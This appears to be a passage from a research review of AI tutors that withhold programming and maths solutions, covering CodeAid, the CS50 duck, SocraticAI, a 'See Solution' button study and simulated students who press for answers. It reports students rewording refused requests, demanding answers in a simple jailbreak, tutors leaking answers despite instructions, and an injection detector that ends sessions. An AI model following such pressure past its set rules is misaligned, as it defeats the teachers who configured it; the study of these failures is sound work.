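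Suppose a student asks CodeAid how to count the vowels in a word. In the version used after a mid-semester update, the model writes working code, and a second step turns it into pseudo-code, an outline in near-ordinary language such as "for each letter, if it is a vowel, add one to the count". The student sees only the outline and has to write the C code. If the student submits faulty code, CodeAid generates a corrected version, compares the two line by line, then highlights the lines to change, remove or add and explains each one. Persuading the model to write the full solution achieves little here, because the interface doesn't display the finished code. Answers to general questions are less protected because they are ordinary text, and mainly the examples in the prompt keep code out of them.

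CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, has a chatbot called the duck, after programmers' habit of explaining a bug to a rubber duck. *Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an open chat with GPT-4. The system prompt tells the model to act as a teaching assistant, and the software adds further fixed instructions around each student message. The paper doesn't mention any step that removes code from a reply.

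A separate check scans incoming messages for unusual patterns of symbols, which can signal an attempt to override the instructions. If it finds any, GPT-4 classifies whether the message is an attack, and the software ends the session if it is. A plain-English plea that the homework is due in an hour would probably not trigger this check.

### Question checks and usage limits

The duck also limits how often students can ask. Each student starts with ten hearts, uses one per message and regains one every three minutes. That allows 30 messages in the first hour and 20 an hour after that, which is still plenty for a student who keeps asking for the answer. The designers wanted to control costs and encourage students to think before asking. The tutor in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an even lighter limit, a ten-second wait after every five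 questions.

SocraticAI is much stricter. In an introductory course at Ashoka University in India, each student could ask it eight questions a day (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025, *SocraticAI*). Before getting help, students had to describe their approach, what they had tried, and the concept or detail they didn't understand. The software checked that the submission was complete and relevant. Afterwards, students had to write what they had learned or what was still unclear. Repeating a refused request uses up questions a student may need later, but the limit also restricts students who are really stuck.

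Over three weeks, students moved from complaints like "My code doesn't work" to specific questions, such as how a recursive function stops. About 75% consistently wrote reflections that identified a misconception or a next step. But the study had no comparison group and the form required specific questions, so it isn't clear how much the students' habits changed. Sunil and Thakkar also report that some students tried to get around the reflection step or reworded prohibited requests for solutions, but they don't say how many tried or how many succeeded.

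### How many students asked, and how many got the solution

| Assistant | Course | Students and queries | Asked for a direct solution | Got one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeHelp | Introductory computer and data science, 52 students | 49 users; 2,569 queries | No count | No count |
| CodeAid | Second-year C programming, about 700 students | 372 users; 8,132 queries and 1,986 follow-ups | 10% of 1,749 sampled queries | 2% of the same sample |
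| CS50 duck | Harvard's CS50, on campus and online | About 211,000 users; 10 million queries by November 2024 | No count | No count; 22% of replies had a code block |
| SocraticAI | Introductory computer science | No count | No count | No count |

CodeHelp's total comes from a screenshot of the instructor's page. The screenshot lists 57 accounts, so the total probably includes a few people who weren't among the 52. The instructor judged that CodeHelp did not give away the answer, but had also helped to build it.

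CodeAid is the only one of the four with figures for both requests and solutions. In the sample, students asked for code outright in 185 queries and how to go about writing something in 237. In 385 more, they asked for help fixing faulty code, which may also be a way of asking for the solution. CodeAid replied with one to three lines of code that solved a specific problem in 37 cases, all from the two functions that answered questions in ordinary text. Kazemitabaar and colleagues don't report how many of these replies were to outright requests, but at most a fifth of those requests succeeded.

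That count excludes another 6% of replies that gave pseudo-code for the specific behaviour the student wanted, which Kazemitabaar and colleagues concede may have revealed the main idea. Including these replies raises the overall figure from 2%, for real code alone, to about 8%. For the function that helps students write code, they classified 53% of 77 sampled replies as exact solutions to the request, presumably in pseudo-code.

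In *Improving AI in CS50*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) counted code blocks in the duck's replies. The duck was instructed not to write solutions, but code blocks appeared in 22% of its replies and in 48% of conversations. After the course switched the duck from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the share of conversations with code rose from 44% to 56%, though students' questions may also have changed. The researchers blame "instruction dilution", in which a model fails to follow some of the rules in a long and detailed system prompt.

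A code block can hold a generic example or the student's own code, so the 22% is not a leakage rate. However, they found that the duck often supplied a full answer when it offered "a basic example". They have since trained a version of the model on 50 example conversations and report that it follows their teaching goals better.

*On the Helpfulness of a Zero-Shot Socratic Tutor* (Gold and Geng, 2024) gives a clearer count for a tutor with instructions alone. Gold and Geng gave GPT-4 the homework and solutions for a data science course with 127 students, and told it to answer each message with a guiding question. A person with a strong background in the subject then rated 347 exchanges, each about one homework problem. The tutor gave the complete answer in 12% of them, or about one in eight, and the main idea in another 19%. Gold and Geng say that it only rarely leaked the solution directly,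 which understates how often it did.

This figure and CodeAid's 2% measure different things, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that using software to hide code helps. An exchange about a problem can contain many replies, each of which could leak the answer. Gold and Geng's tutor also had the answer key, and their rater could count an answer given in plain words as a leak.

### Solutions without a code block

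One of the example replies that Liffiton and colleagues published shows how a solution can get past CodeHelp's filter. A student had written a Python function to remove a letter from a word, but it used remove(), which doesn't work on text. CodeHelp explained the error and gave the exact expression to use instead, word.replace(character, ''). The expression was part of a sentence, so there was no code block for the filter to remove. The student only had to swap it in to correct the mistake, though a human tutor might well have given the same help with such a small error.

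Another student pasted in an assignment to write a while loop that prints a word backwards, one letter per line. CodeHelp's prompt tells the model to return an error if the student's message is a command, but the model answered anyway. It described finding the length of the text, counting down from that number to 0 and using each number as a position. The answer gave most of the method without a code block. It was also wrong, because Python numbers positions from 0, so an 11-character text has no position 11. The designers probably didn't intend to leave students to find mistakes like this.

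To catch such replies, something has to judge what the words give away, as Kadir's design does at some cost in helpfulness.

Removing code also removes examples that students need. CodeAid's users rated replies without example code poorly, and halfway through the semester they asked for more examples and documentation. The designers added standard documentation for relevant C functions, including short examples that the model hadn't written. They suggest that future tools could show example code when a question isn't directly related to graded work. This is difficult because minor changes could often turn the duck's examples into a complete homework solution, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues found.

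Students also find it harder to check an answer when they can't see the code. In the CodeAid sample, 79% of replies were correct. Students can run working code from ChatGPT at once, but CodeAid users often had to write a small program before finding out that the advice was wrong.

Teachers don't agree on how strict an assistant should be either. Liu, Zhao and colleagues asked 29 of the course's teaching fellows to compare replies to 50 student questions. Some replies came from the duck's existing prompt and others from a stricter one that told it to ask leading questions and not diagnose errors. When students had asked for code, the fellows preferred the stricter reply 54% of the time and the existing prompt's reply 41%. For debugging, they preferred the existing prompt's reply by 53% to 46%. Fellows with at least two semesters' experience leaned more towards the stricter version in both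 cases.

### What students thought, and how many used ChatGPT

Most students liked these assistants. Of the 45 who answered the CodeHelp survey, 95% wanted to use it in later courses, and one praised it because it "never handed me the answer on a silver platter". About half had no concerns, but 14 found it hard to use, often because they didn't know how to ask about something they didn't understand. In the duck's end-of-semester survey, 86% said they loved or liked the course's AI tools, though Liu, Zenke and colleagues note that some students wanted looser usage limits. That survey wasn't anonymous, which may have discouraged criticism. SocraticAI's users said the required steps made them slow down and think.

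An anonymous survey after the CodeAid course provides the best evidence on whether students turned to other tools. The course had banned ChatGPT for coursework, but 57% of the 200 respondents had used it, including 19% who had not used CodeAid. Ninety respondents used ChatGPT at least sometimes, compared with 66 who used CodeAid at least sometimes. Those who had used both said they learned more about C from ChatGPT.

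Students' reasons for using ChatGPT included its fuller answers and code examples, which related to CodeAid's restriction, and its simpler interface and longer message limit, which did not. CodeAid also ran on an older model for the first half of the course and made students rate each reply before they could ask another question. The survey, which fewer than a third of the class answered, shows that many students used ChatGPT even though it was banned and they had CodeAid. It doesn't establish whether they left CodeAid because it had refused to give them code.

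Students don't necessarily find a restricted tutor less useful. In a mid-semester survey of 50 students by Gold and Geng, 68% had used the tutor and 60% had used ChatGPT. On average, users rated the tutor 4.0 out of 5 for helping them learn and rated ChatGPT 3.6, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Course staff still worry that students will leave for other AI tools. CS50 treats the use of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and similar tools as academic dishonesty unless a course explicitly allows it, and the duck's designers hope that an approved chatbot will make students less likely to break this rule. Many of the eight programming teachers Kazemitabaar and colleagues interviewed wanted CodeAid to do more to keep students from switching. Several suggested showing the code after repeated failed attempts, perhaps with a points deduction or a task to complete before the student could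 continue. One objected that a teaching assistant who isn't allowed to show the solution is a good model for the software. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues warn in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (2025) that overly strict tools may push students towards chatbots whose conversations teachers can't see. They tested an assistant that let students turn the restriction off.

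## A programming course with a "See Solution" button

Kapoor and colleagues tested an assistant that refused to write code in its chat but had a "See Solution" button that did. They used it in one weekly lab of a large introductory programming course at an Australasian university in the second half of 2024. Students knew about the button and could press it without penalty, so the logs show how many wanted a solution when getting one took only a click. Researchers can't get that figure from a tutor that always refuses, because some students never ask and others look for solutions elsewhere.

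### The chat, the button and the tasks

Of the course's 1,034 students, 885 submitted code for at least one of three C programming tasks. In the first, they had to write a function that tests whether a number is prime. The second gave them a function meant to find repeated values in a list, but it compared each value with itself. The third gave them a function meant to add up the values around a cell in a grid, but it failed near the edge, where it tried to read cells that didn't exist. Together, the tasks counted for 0.1% of the course grade.

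The chat ran on GPT-4o with a system prompt adapted from CodeHelp's. The model received the student's code and earlier messages but not the problem description, because the researchers wanted students to practise describing a problem. Once a student had started a chat, the button sent the model the same code and messages, the problem description, and a different prompt that asked for a complete solution. The model generated a new solution each time, and one student said it wasn't always accurate.

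In a sample chat, the restricted version also gave away most of a solution. A student asked for the prime-number function, and the assistant refused. The student then asked how to check for a prime, and the assistant described looping from 2 up to the square root and testing for divisibility. When the student asked what the if statement should look like, the assistant gave the exact loop condition and the values to return. This would count as a leak under the broader definitions of answer leakage. Kapoor and colleagues don't report how often the assistant gave away this much.

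### Who pressed the button

Half of the students (440) pressed the button at least once. Of these, 160 used it for one problem, 158 for two and 122 for all three, so 14% of all students looked at every solution. They clicked it 1,049 times in total, including repeat clicks for the same problem.

On the repeated-values task, 17% of students pressed the button, compared with 39% for the prime-number function and 38% for the grid. The figure may have been lower because students only had to start the inner loop one place later, which the chat could explain in a sentence. The other two tasks required them to write a function or add boundary checks, and one student who pressed the button for the grid said they hadn't known how to do such checks.

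Kapoor and colleagues compared use of the button with students' average marks in three supervised pen-and-paper exams. Students who never pressed it averaged 73, and those who pressed it for one or two problems averaged 72 and 73. Only those who pressed it for all three did worse, with an average of 66. The differences among the four groups were statistically significant (p = 0.002). Dividing the class into quartiles by exam average shows a similar pattern:

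| Exam quartile | Students | Never pressed | One problem | Two problems | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (7 to 59) | 227 | 48% | 20% | 13% | 19% |
| Second (to 75) | 224 | 46% | 16% | 23% | 16% |
| Third (to 86) | 223 | 49% | 18% | 21% | 12% |
| Highest (to 99) | 211 | 58% | 18% | 15% | 9% |

The weakest students were no more likely than those in the middle to press the button at least once. But they were more likely than the middle students to view all three solutions, and twice as likely as the strongest students. Only about a third of the students who viewed all three came from the lowest quartile, though. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that repeated use over a longer period might help identify students at risk, but use in a single lab would not identify them reliably.

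The link with exam marks is a correlation. Looking at solutions to three small tasks in one lab is unlikely to have caused a seven-point gap in the average over three exams. Kapoor and colleagues think struggling students probably needed the solutions more. Some students may also have relied on solutions throughout the course and learned less as a result, but one lab is too little evidence to tell.

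Students who seek answers aren't always weaker. In the online fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, students who sought answers started at about the same level as those who sought hints, although a test of three easy problems could have missed a difference. The answer-seekers also gave up more often later, skipping 13% of the problems they had to do alone, compared with 5% for the hint-seekers.

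### Did the deadline matter?

The lab was due just before midnight on 7 October. That day, 258 students (29%) ran or submitted code for the first time, and half of them used the button. For each of the previous six days, the share among students who started that day was between 49% and 54%. It was lower, at 35%, only among the 54 students who started on 30 September. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.55). If the starting day made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than half the time.

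Kapoor and colleagues also report that the lowest quartile made 52% of its solution clicks and 52% of its code submissions on the last day. In the highest quartile, the last day accounted for 8% of clicks and 11% of submissions. The weakest students clicked late because they did much of their work late, and there is no sign that the deadline or a late start made a student more likely to want the solution.

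This comparison could still miss some effects of time pressure. It counts a student who started on the last morning the same as one who started an hour before midnight, and students who plan ahead may differ from late starters in other ways. The preprint, *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025), states that use of the button "is independent of procrastination". The published version states that it "appears largely independent", which fits the evidence better.

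*Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026), a University of Sydney study, found something similar with a different method, analysing 962 prompts that 105 first-year software engineering students had recorded in journals. Students seemed to hand whole problems to the AI more often in weeks with deadlines, but the rise did not hold once the researchers accounted for which prompts came from the same student. A few students who write many such prompts in one week can make it look as if the whole class has changed. The students also chose what to record, and may have left out some of the requests that reflected worst on them.

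### The reasons students gave

After the tasks, 839 students explained in writing why they had or hadn't used the button. The most frequent reason for pressing it was to get help with the problem. The study can't show how common each reason was, because one researcher sorted the replies into themes without counting them.

Some of these students had got stuck after several attempts, and others wanted to check their work or work backwards from the answer. One looked at the solution only after asking the chat five or six questions, to see whether their thinking was on the right track. These students resemble those who studied the bottom-out hint in the geometry tutor.

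Others cited time pressure, including one student who was submitting late and said they would otherwise have tried the problem first. Another reason was weak self-control. One student admitted to getting lazy, and another asked the course staff, "don't give us the option to be lazy." A few pressed the button out of curiosity, such as to compare the model's solution with their own. This fits the logs, in which 37 of the 440 users (8%) had already solved at least one problem before first pressing the button for it.

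Most students who never pressed the button said they valued solving the problem themselves or would learn more that way. Some found the chat helpful enough. Others said pressing the button felt like cheating, even though the course allowed it. Students earned a mark for completing these written questions, so they may have favored reasons that made them look conscientious.

Late starters pressed the button no more often than others, but time pressure could still be a reason for some students. A student who starts four days early may have only an hour free that evening, and early starters may press it for other reasons. Kapoor and colleagues describe these results as mixed and call for further research.

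### What the 50% measures

Course staff demonstrated the "See Solution" button in a lecture and told students that they were welcome to use the generated solution. Only one student asked on the class forum whether they would lose marks for using it. *TutorTrace* (2026), which introduces a dataset of students' behaviour while programming with AI, cites the 50% as evidence that students bypass limits on a model's output when given the option. Kapoor and colleagues also use the word "bypass" in their conclusion, although these students didn't circumvent anything. The 50% measures demand for solutions when students have permission to see them. It doesn't measure how many students would try to get solutions from a tutor that had no such button, or how many would succeed.

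The lab may also have increased that demand. The first task was to ask the chat to write the function, which the researchers knew the assistant would refuse to do, so every student who followed the instructions began with a refusal while a solution was one click away. The assistant did not have the problem description, which may have frustrated others, and 6% of students disagreed that its replies were correct or helpful. Students had also seen in advance that they would have to comment on the button, which may have led some to try it. On the other hand, students had about a week to get a solution from ChatGPT or a classmate, and the logs would not show that.

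In an earlier study, *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education*, Denny, MacNeil and colleagues (2024) gave 813 students in Auckland almost the same three tasks with CodeHelp, which had no solution button. Asked what mattered most in such an assistant, students said they wanted it to teach them how to reach a solution, not hand them one. That seems to conflict with half of this class using the button, but the earlier students were a different group, and they were describing an ideal assistant, not deciding what to do about a task they had to finish. Someone can sincerely want a tutor that withholds answers and still click when it offers one, as the student who asked for no option to be lazy evidently understood.

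In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68% of the students surveyed preferred direct responses over indirect scaffolding, while 62% of educators preferred the scaffolding.

### Experiments without the button and with random access to it

In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) removed the button and tested whether the missing problem description mattered. They gave 132 volunteers at an American university Python versions of the three tasks and randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four assistants. Two assistants gave short, direct explanations without full solutions, and the other two only asked guiding questions. One assistant of each type had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat.

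Students rated the direct assistants' help in completing the tasks about the same with this information (4.3 out of 5) as without it (4.2). The chat in the earlier study was also fairly direct, so the missing description probably explains little of the demand for the "See Solution" button. Students rated the Socratic assistant that could see their work lower than the one that couldn't (3.5 compared with 4.1). Eastwood and colleagues suggest that an assistant may seem rigid if it knows the problem but still replies only with questions.

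Nearly all the volunteers (128 of 132) solved all three tasks without a solution button. Twenty (15%) said they had used another chatbot, and 17 of them complained that the assistant's guidance was inadequate. Use of another chatbot was most common (23%) among students whose Socratic assistant could see their work, but that group had only 30 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between 15% and 50% suggests that many students who would press a permitted solution button don't look for solutions elsewhere when there is no button. But these were volunteers at another university, and some may not have admitted to using another tool.

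Neither study shows how access to a solution button affects learning. Two of the researchers from the Turkish school experiment and a colleague tested a similar button in a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students. All the students received automatic tips at key moments in their games. One randomly chosen group could also request help at any time, including the best next move. *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports that students with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, so some of the difference may come from less practice.

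Requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, Hamsa Bastani, another of the researchers, explains that students said in interviews they knew too much help would hurt their learning, but clicked anyway when they were in a difficult position. Strong players also overused the button, whereas the best students in the programming course pressed it less than the others. The button reduced learning less for students who had spent more hours a week on chess beforehand, but they still learned less than students without it.

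The chess experiment provides much better evidence that a permitted answer button can reduce learning than the programming study does. The reduction could be quite different in size in a programming course, because the chess players could ask for help at every move for 12 weeks, while Kapoor and colleagues' students had three short tasks in a single lab.

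## How students respond to guidance in recorded chats

Neagu and colleagues used recorded chats from nine datasets to study what students do when a tutor replies with a question, which the "See Solution" button did not show. They scored each chat for the tutor's scaffolding and for student uptake, which is how far the student follows the tutor's questions and suggested steps rather than steering the chat elsewhere. They report 9,490 chats in total, though their counts for the separate datasets add up to 9,098.

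Most benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers use for AI tutors grade only the tutor's replies. A tutor gets credit for a good guiding question whether or not a real student would bother to answer it. The study was designed to test the assumption that students would respond to such guidance.

### One exchange and its two scores

In a chat from MathDial, a benchmark of school mathematics dialogues, a student is working out how many flights of stairs Janice walks in a day. The student has found that she goes down 9. The tutor confirms this and asks for the total if she goes up 15 and down 9, and the student answers 24. On their poster about the study, Neagu and colleagues show a scaffolding score of 4 for the tutor's question and an uptake score of +1, the maximum, for the student's answer.

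The scaffolding scale runs from 1 to 5. A tutor scores 1 for stating the answer or the next result without addressing the student's work or asking anything. It scores 3 for giving away part of the answer or asking a question so leading that the answer is obvious. A 4 requires withholding the answer and asking about the step the student has reached. A 5 requires a short, precise question that leaves all the thinking to the student. The staircase question may have scored below 5 because it lists both of the numbers to add.

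For uptake, each student message first gets a rating x from 1 (follows the tutor) to 5 (overrides the tutor), which the researchers convert into the uptake score u:

u = (3 − x) / 2

The table applies this scale to the staircase question. Only the first reply comes from the dataset, and the others are illustrations.

| x | Uptake | What the student does | Reply to the staircase question |
|---|---|---|---|
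| 1 | +1 | Answers, or admits to being lost | Gives 24 |
| 2 | +0.5 | Answers and adds a thought or question | Gives 24 and asks if that makes 48 in two days |
| 3 | 0 | Partly answers and partly steers | Starts adding, then asks if landings count |
| 4 | −0.5 | Passes over the question to ask another | Asks how to draw the staircase |
| 5 | −1 | Rejects the tutor's approach | Refuses to add and demands the total |

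### Scoring by a model, and how well it worked

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each exchange. The researchers gave it the chat so far and a description of both scales, with a warning that long or fluent replies don't count as scaffolding. They had already adjusted the descriptions on 100 chats until the model's scores matched their own. They then averaged the scores over each chat.

A check of the scaffolding scores used 550 pairs of teacher replies, in which people had already labelled one reply as good guidance and the other as poor. The model scored the good reply higher in 516 pairs (94%), scored the two equally in 32, and scored the poor reply higher in 2. The scores therefore distinguish good guidance from poor, but this test doesn't show whether they distinguish guidance that deserves a 3 from guidance that deserves a 4.

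Two people reviewed the model's uptake scores for 282 chats and, on average, agreed with 79% of them. They may have been inclined to agree, since they were judging existing scores rather than giving their own. Agreement was lowest (57%) for chats with an average rating of about 2, because it was hard to tell whether a student had only answered or had also added something. It was above 90% for chats with ratings of about 4 or 5. The model therefore seems fairly reliable at recognising students who ignore the tutor's guidance, which matters most here.

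### Benchmarks and real students

In the four benchmarks, the tutor opens with a question and the chat continues until the student solves the problem. In the five deployments, real students start the chat, choose what to ask and leave when they like. CoMTA contains chats with Khan Academy's mathematics tutor. RECIPE4U comes from English writing courses at a South Korean college, and StemChat comes from Lambda Feedback, a self-study platform for science and engineering students at Imperial College London. According to Neagu and colleagues, these three chatbots were told to guide students and not reveal answers outright. The chatbots in StudyChat and MathsChat had no such instructions. StudyChat comes from the university AI course whose replies Lee and colleagues graded, and MathsChat's chatbot looks up course material for mathematics students.

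| Dataset | Tutor and student | Chats | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to +1) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Person, simulated student | 2,018 | 3.70 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| MathTutorBench | Person, real or simulated student | 374 | 3.97 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| QATD2k | Person, real student | 1,971 | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| PATS | Model, simulated student | 1,920 | 3.60 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
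| CoMTA | Guiding chatbot, real student | 162 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| RECIPE4U | Guiding chatbot, real student | 417 | 2.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| StemChat | Guiding chatbot, real student | 422 | 2.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| StudyChat | Ordinary chatbot, real student | 1,732 | 1.67 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| MathsChat | Ordinary chatbot, real student | 82 | 1.41 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

Uptake was much lower in StemChat and RECIPE4U than in the benchmarks. StemChat's average of 0.30 was still positive, so its students followed the chatbot more than they steered it. Their chats varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.41. If the chats' averages followed a bell curve, a little under a quarter would fall below zero. The slightly negative averages for StudyChat and MathsChat are weak evidence of how students treat guidance, because those chatbots offered hardly any.

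The comparison between QATD2k and StemChat is more useful. The human tutors in QATD2k gave only slightly more scaffolding than the StemChat chatbot, yet their students' uptake was more than twice as high. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students are reluctant to seem rude to a person and that a chatbot lacks the authority to insist on its questions. The figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because QATD2k's students were schoolchildren doing mathematics and their tutors led the chat, which could also have affected uptake.

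### CoMTA and the wider use of Khanmigo

CoMTA looks like an exception, with high scores for both guidance and uptake, but Khan Academy selected its chats to show effective use. The dataset's main purpose was also different. As Downes notes in a commentary, the accompanying paper examines how accurately models do mathematics while tutoring.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports less favourable results from a two-year experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, among low-performing students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khanmigo was available while students practised on Khan Academy, but they had to ask it for help. Almost all (96%) tried it at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

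Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that many students sent off-topic messages or tried to talk Khanmigo into giving them the answers, but doesn't say how many. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that access to the tutor didn't improve mathematics performance more than Khan Academy practice alone. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that low use may explain this.

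The same school district later tried a different tutor. Its chatbot appeared automatically, and students had to answer correctly before moving on. Chalkbeat reports that students with this chatbot worked more slowly but more accurately than a comparison group, and did slightly better on similar problems a week later without AI. Making guidance harder to skip may therefore help, at least in a closely controlled setting.

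### Does more guidance lead to more uptake?

If good guidance persuaded students to cooperate, chats with more scaffolding should show more uptake. Neagu and colleagues tested this with Spearman correlations, which measure how closely the chats' rankings on the two scores match.

In individual datasets, the correlations range from −0.08 to 0.33. When the researchers pooled the chats in each group, the correlations were 0.02 for the benchmarks, 0.35 for the chatbots instructed to guide and 0.31 for the ordinary chatbots. The benchmark figure may be close to zero because nearly all of those students cooperated, which left little variation in uptake to explain.

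The pooled correlation of 0.35 is higher than the correlation in any of the three datasets, so some of it must come from differences between them. CoMTA scored high on both measures and the other two scored lower on both, which makes scaffolding and uptake look more closely linked in the pooled data than they are within each dataset. Even RECIPE4U's correlation of 0.33 means that the ranking on one measure accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the ranking on the other.

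The correlation could also arise without guidance having any effect on students. When a student demands the answer and the chatbot gives it, the demand lowers the uptake score and giving the answer lowers the scaffolding score. Here the student has influenced the tutor. GPT-5-mini also produced both scores together, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the results.

Lee and colleagues compared students' next messages after different kinds of chatbot reply in StudyChat. After a full solution, 30% of the next messages asked the chatbot to write text or code, compared with 19% after an explanation. After the 288 replies that prompted students to think or try something, 24% did, and 34% supplied more context, such as code or an error message. The replies may not have caused these differences, because students who want code written are also more likely to get a full solution in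 the first place.

### A StemChat conversation that ends with the answer

The self-study chat mentioned earlier, in which a student got the answer by demanding it, comes from StemChat. Neagu and colleagues chart part of it exchange by exchange, and the chatbot's scaffolding score stays high until the demand. The demand was a very simple pedagogical jailbreak, and it led to answer leakage.

An average over the whole chat can hide the moment when a student demands the answer and gets it. Suppose a student follows four guiding questions, each with a scaffolding score of 4, then demands the answer and receives it. The student's uptake scores are four +1s and one −1, which average 0.6. The chatbot's scaffolding scores are four 4s and one 1, which average 3.4. Both averages are better than StemChat's overall averages.

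Low uptake doesn't measure how often students extract answers either, because a student also scores low for changing the topic, asking about a more general idea or choosing another method, none of which requires the tutor to reveal anything. But a student who says "I don't know" after every question gets the full +1, even if the tutor eventually supplies the answer, and so does a student who guesses. The bare answers that students sent to Khanmigo would probably also score high, whether or not the students had done any working.

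The scores leave out some of the quickest ways to get an answer. The researchers excluded chats with only one exchange, so the scores don't cover a student who pastes in a problem, gets the solution and leaves. They also didn't score uptake for a student's opening message, because the tutor hadn't yet offered any guidance. These and other exclusions removed 151 of StemChat's 573 chats.

### How many students asked for the answer?

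Neagu and colleagues don't count how often students asked for the answer or how often tutors disclosed it. StemChat's average scaffolding score of 2.86 suggests that partial disclosures were common, but the scores can't replace a count because the scoring model also gave low scores to replies that repeated a correct answer the student had already found. Such replies were common in the real deployments.

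Two of the underlying datasets have more relevant counts. Han, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *RECIPE4U*, sorted 1,913 messages from 212 students by purpose. Only 60 messages (3%) asked the chatbot to write text for the student, while 402 (21%) answered its questions. Another 164 asked for revisions other than language corrections, and some of these may also have been attempts to have the chatbot do the work. Han and colleagues had the chatbot act as an English teacher giving step-by-step guidance, but they don't mention a rule against writing text for students. The 60 requests are therefore evidence that some students wanted text written for them, not that they were trying to get round a known restriction. The exercise began with the chatbot asking students what they had learned in class, which helps explain why so many messages answered its questions.

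McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, found many more requests for finished work. Of 16,851 messages from 203 students, 4,336 (26%) asked the chatbot to write something, usually code or text for a report. Conceptual questions were more common, at 5,199 (31%). The writing requests include summaries and conversions, so not all of them sought assignment answers. McNichols and colleagues had also told students they could use the chatbot however they liked. A language model classified the messages, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators.

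Such requests are hard to count, as an earlier study of Lambda Feedback, the platform behind StemChat, shows. For *How Do I ...?*, Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) collected chats from 41 engineering students over two months. One category of request included messages such as "im not sure can you just tell me" and "can u do it", but also requests for flash cards and a summary of the main points. A total for that category would mix students who wanted the chatbot to do the problem with students who wanted study material. The platform also let these students see the solutions whether or not they used the chatbot, so a student who demanded an answer in the chat may have wanted it explained or simply found it easier to ask.

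### When ignoring the tutor might help

Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing guidance isn't necessarily bad for learning, and that it often reflects a mismatch between the tutor's approach and what the student needs. A student who already knows a method has little use for questions that lead up to it. Someone who has finished a problem may only want to check the result, and someone who has been stuck for hours may learn more from a direct answer than from another hint.

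Ai2, an AI research institute, similarly objects that tutor benchmarks tend to reward one behaviour, such as never giving away the answer, regardless of whether it was right for the student at that point. Its alternative is a dataset of 462 real tutoring transcripts in which teachers marked and commented on more than 1,500 key moments.

In the best example on the poster by Neagu and colleagues, taken from CoMTA, the tutor asks a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student asks whether they can use the "a*c method" instead. This method factors a quadratic expression by finding two numbers with the right product and sum. The student ignores the tutor's request and gets an uptake score of −0.5, but plainly intends to solve the equation. The low score here reflects independent thinking, and a good tutor would let the student go ahead.

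Their example of a student checking finished work is weaker. In a MathsChat conversation, the chatbot gives a full solution and the student replies with their own results, which gets an uptake score of −1. The student may have been comparing their work with the solution. The exchange shows that the measure can give a low score to a student who is doing some of the work. But it doesn't show that getting round a tutor's restriction helped anyone, because this chatbot had no instructions to guide students and had already given the answer.

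The poster also concedes that the interaction alone can't distinguish instrumental from executive help-seeking. The student's intention is fairly clear in the CoMTA example, but a bare demand for the answer could come from someone who has worked for two hours or someone who hasn't started. Low uptake therefore isn't evidence of harm in itself. This ambiguity also undermines the claim that bypassing frequently reflects a mismatch, because estimating how often that happens requires knowing what students were trying to do. The poster's examples show only that bypassing can be reasonable.

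They recommend giving both tutors and evaluators more information from outside the chat, such as how long students have worked on a problem, what they have already tried and what they seem to know. Designers of the older tutoring software used similar records to study gaming the system. Researchers can also ask students for their reasons, as Kapoor and colleagues did with students who had pressed the solution button. Even with this information, researchers would need to test students later without help to find out whether a bypass had helped them learn.

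In one semester of StudyChat, students who mainly asked conceptual questions about programming averaged 89 on the exams, while those who often had the chatbot write both code and report text averaged 84. But McNichols and colleagues did not predict exam scores significantly better when they grouped students by how they used the chatbot. Lee and colleagues found that the average level of help students received explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation in exam scores, which was also not statistically significant. Nearly all the replies gave a lot of help, so neither analysis could show what would have happened if the chatbot had withheld more.

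The Turkish school experiment is stronger evidence that easy answers can lower exam scores. But it measured the average effect on everyone who used the ordinary chatbot, so it can't show whether students who used it only to check finished work also learned less.

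## Simulated students who press for the answer

Recorded chats can't show how long a tutor would keep withholding the answer from a determined student, because real students stop when they like and press in different ways on different problems. Simulated students can put the same pressure on every tutor. Zhao and colleagues used them to test eight models as mathematics tutors, counting a conversation as leaked if the tutor revealed the final answer at least once.

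### How the test worked

The researchers took 240 word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems, with 60 at each of four levels of difficulty. In the tutor's system prompt, they included the problem and gave its answer four times, each time with an order not to reveal it. They also warned the tutor that the student would beg, ask misleading questions and pretend to be stuck. This was much more warning than tutors got from the two-line prompt that Muttineni and colleagues used. But the tutors also had the answer, even for problems that a small model might have got wrong by itself.

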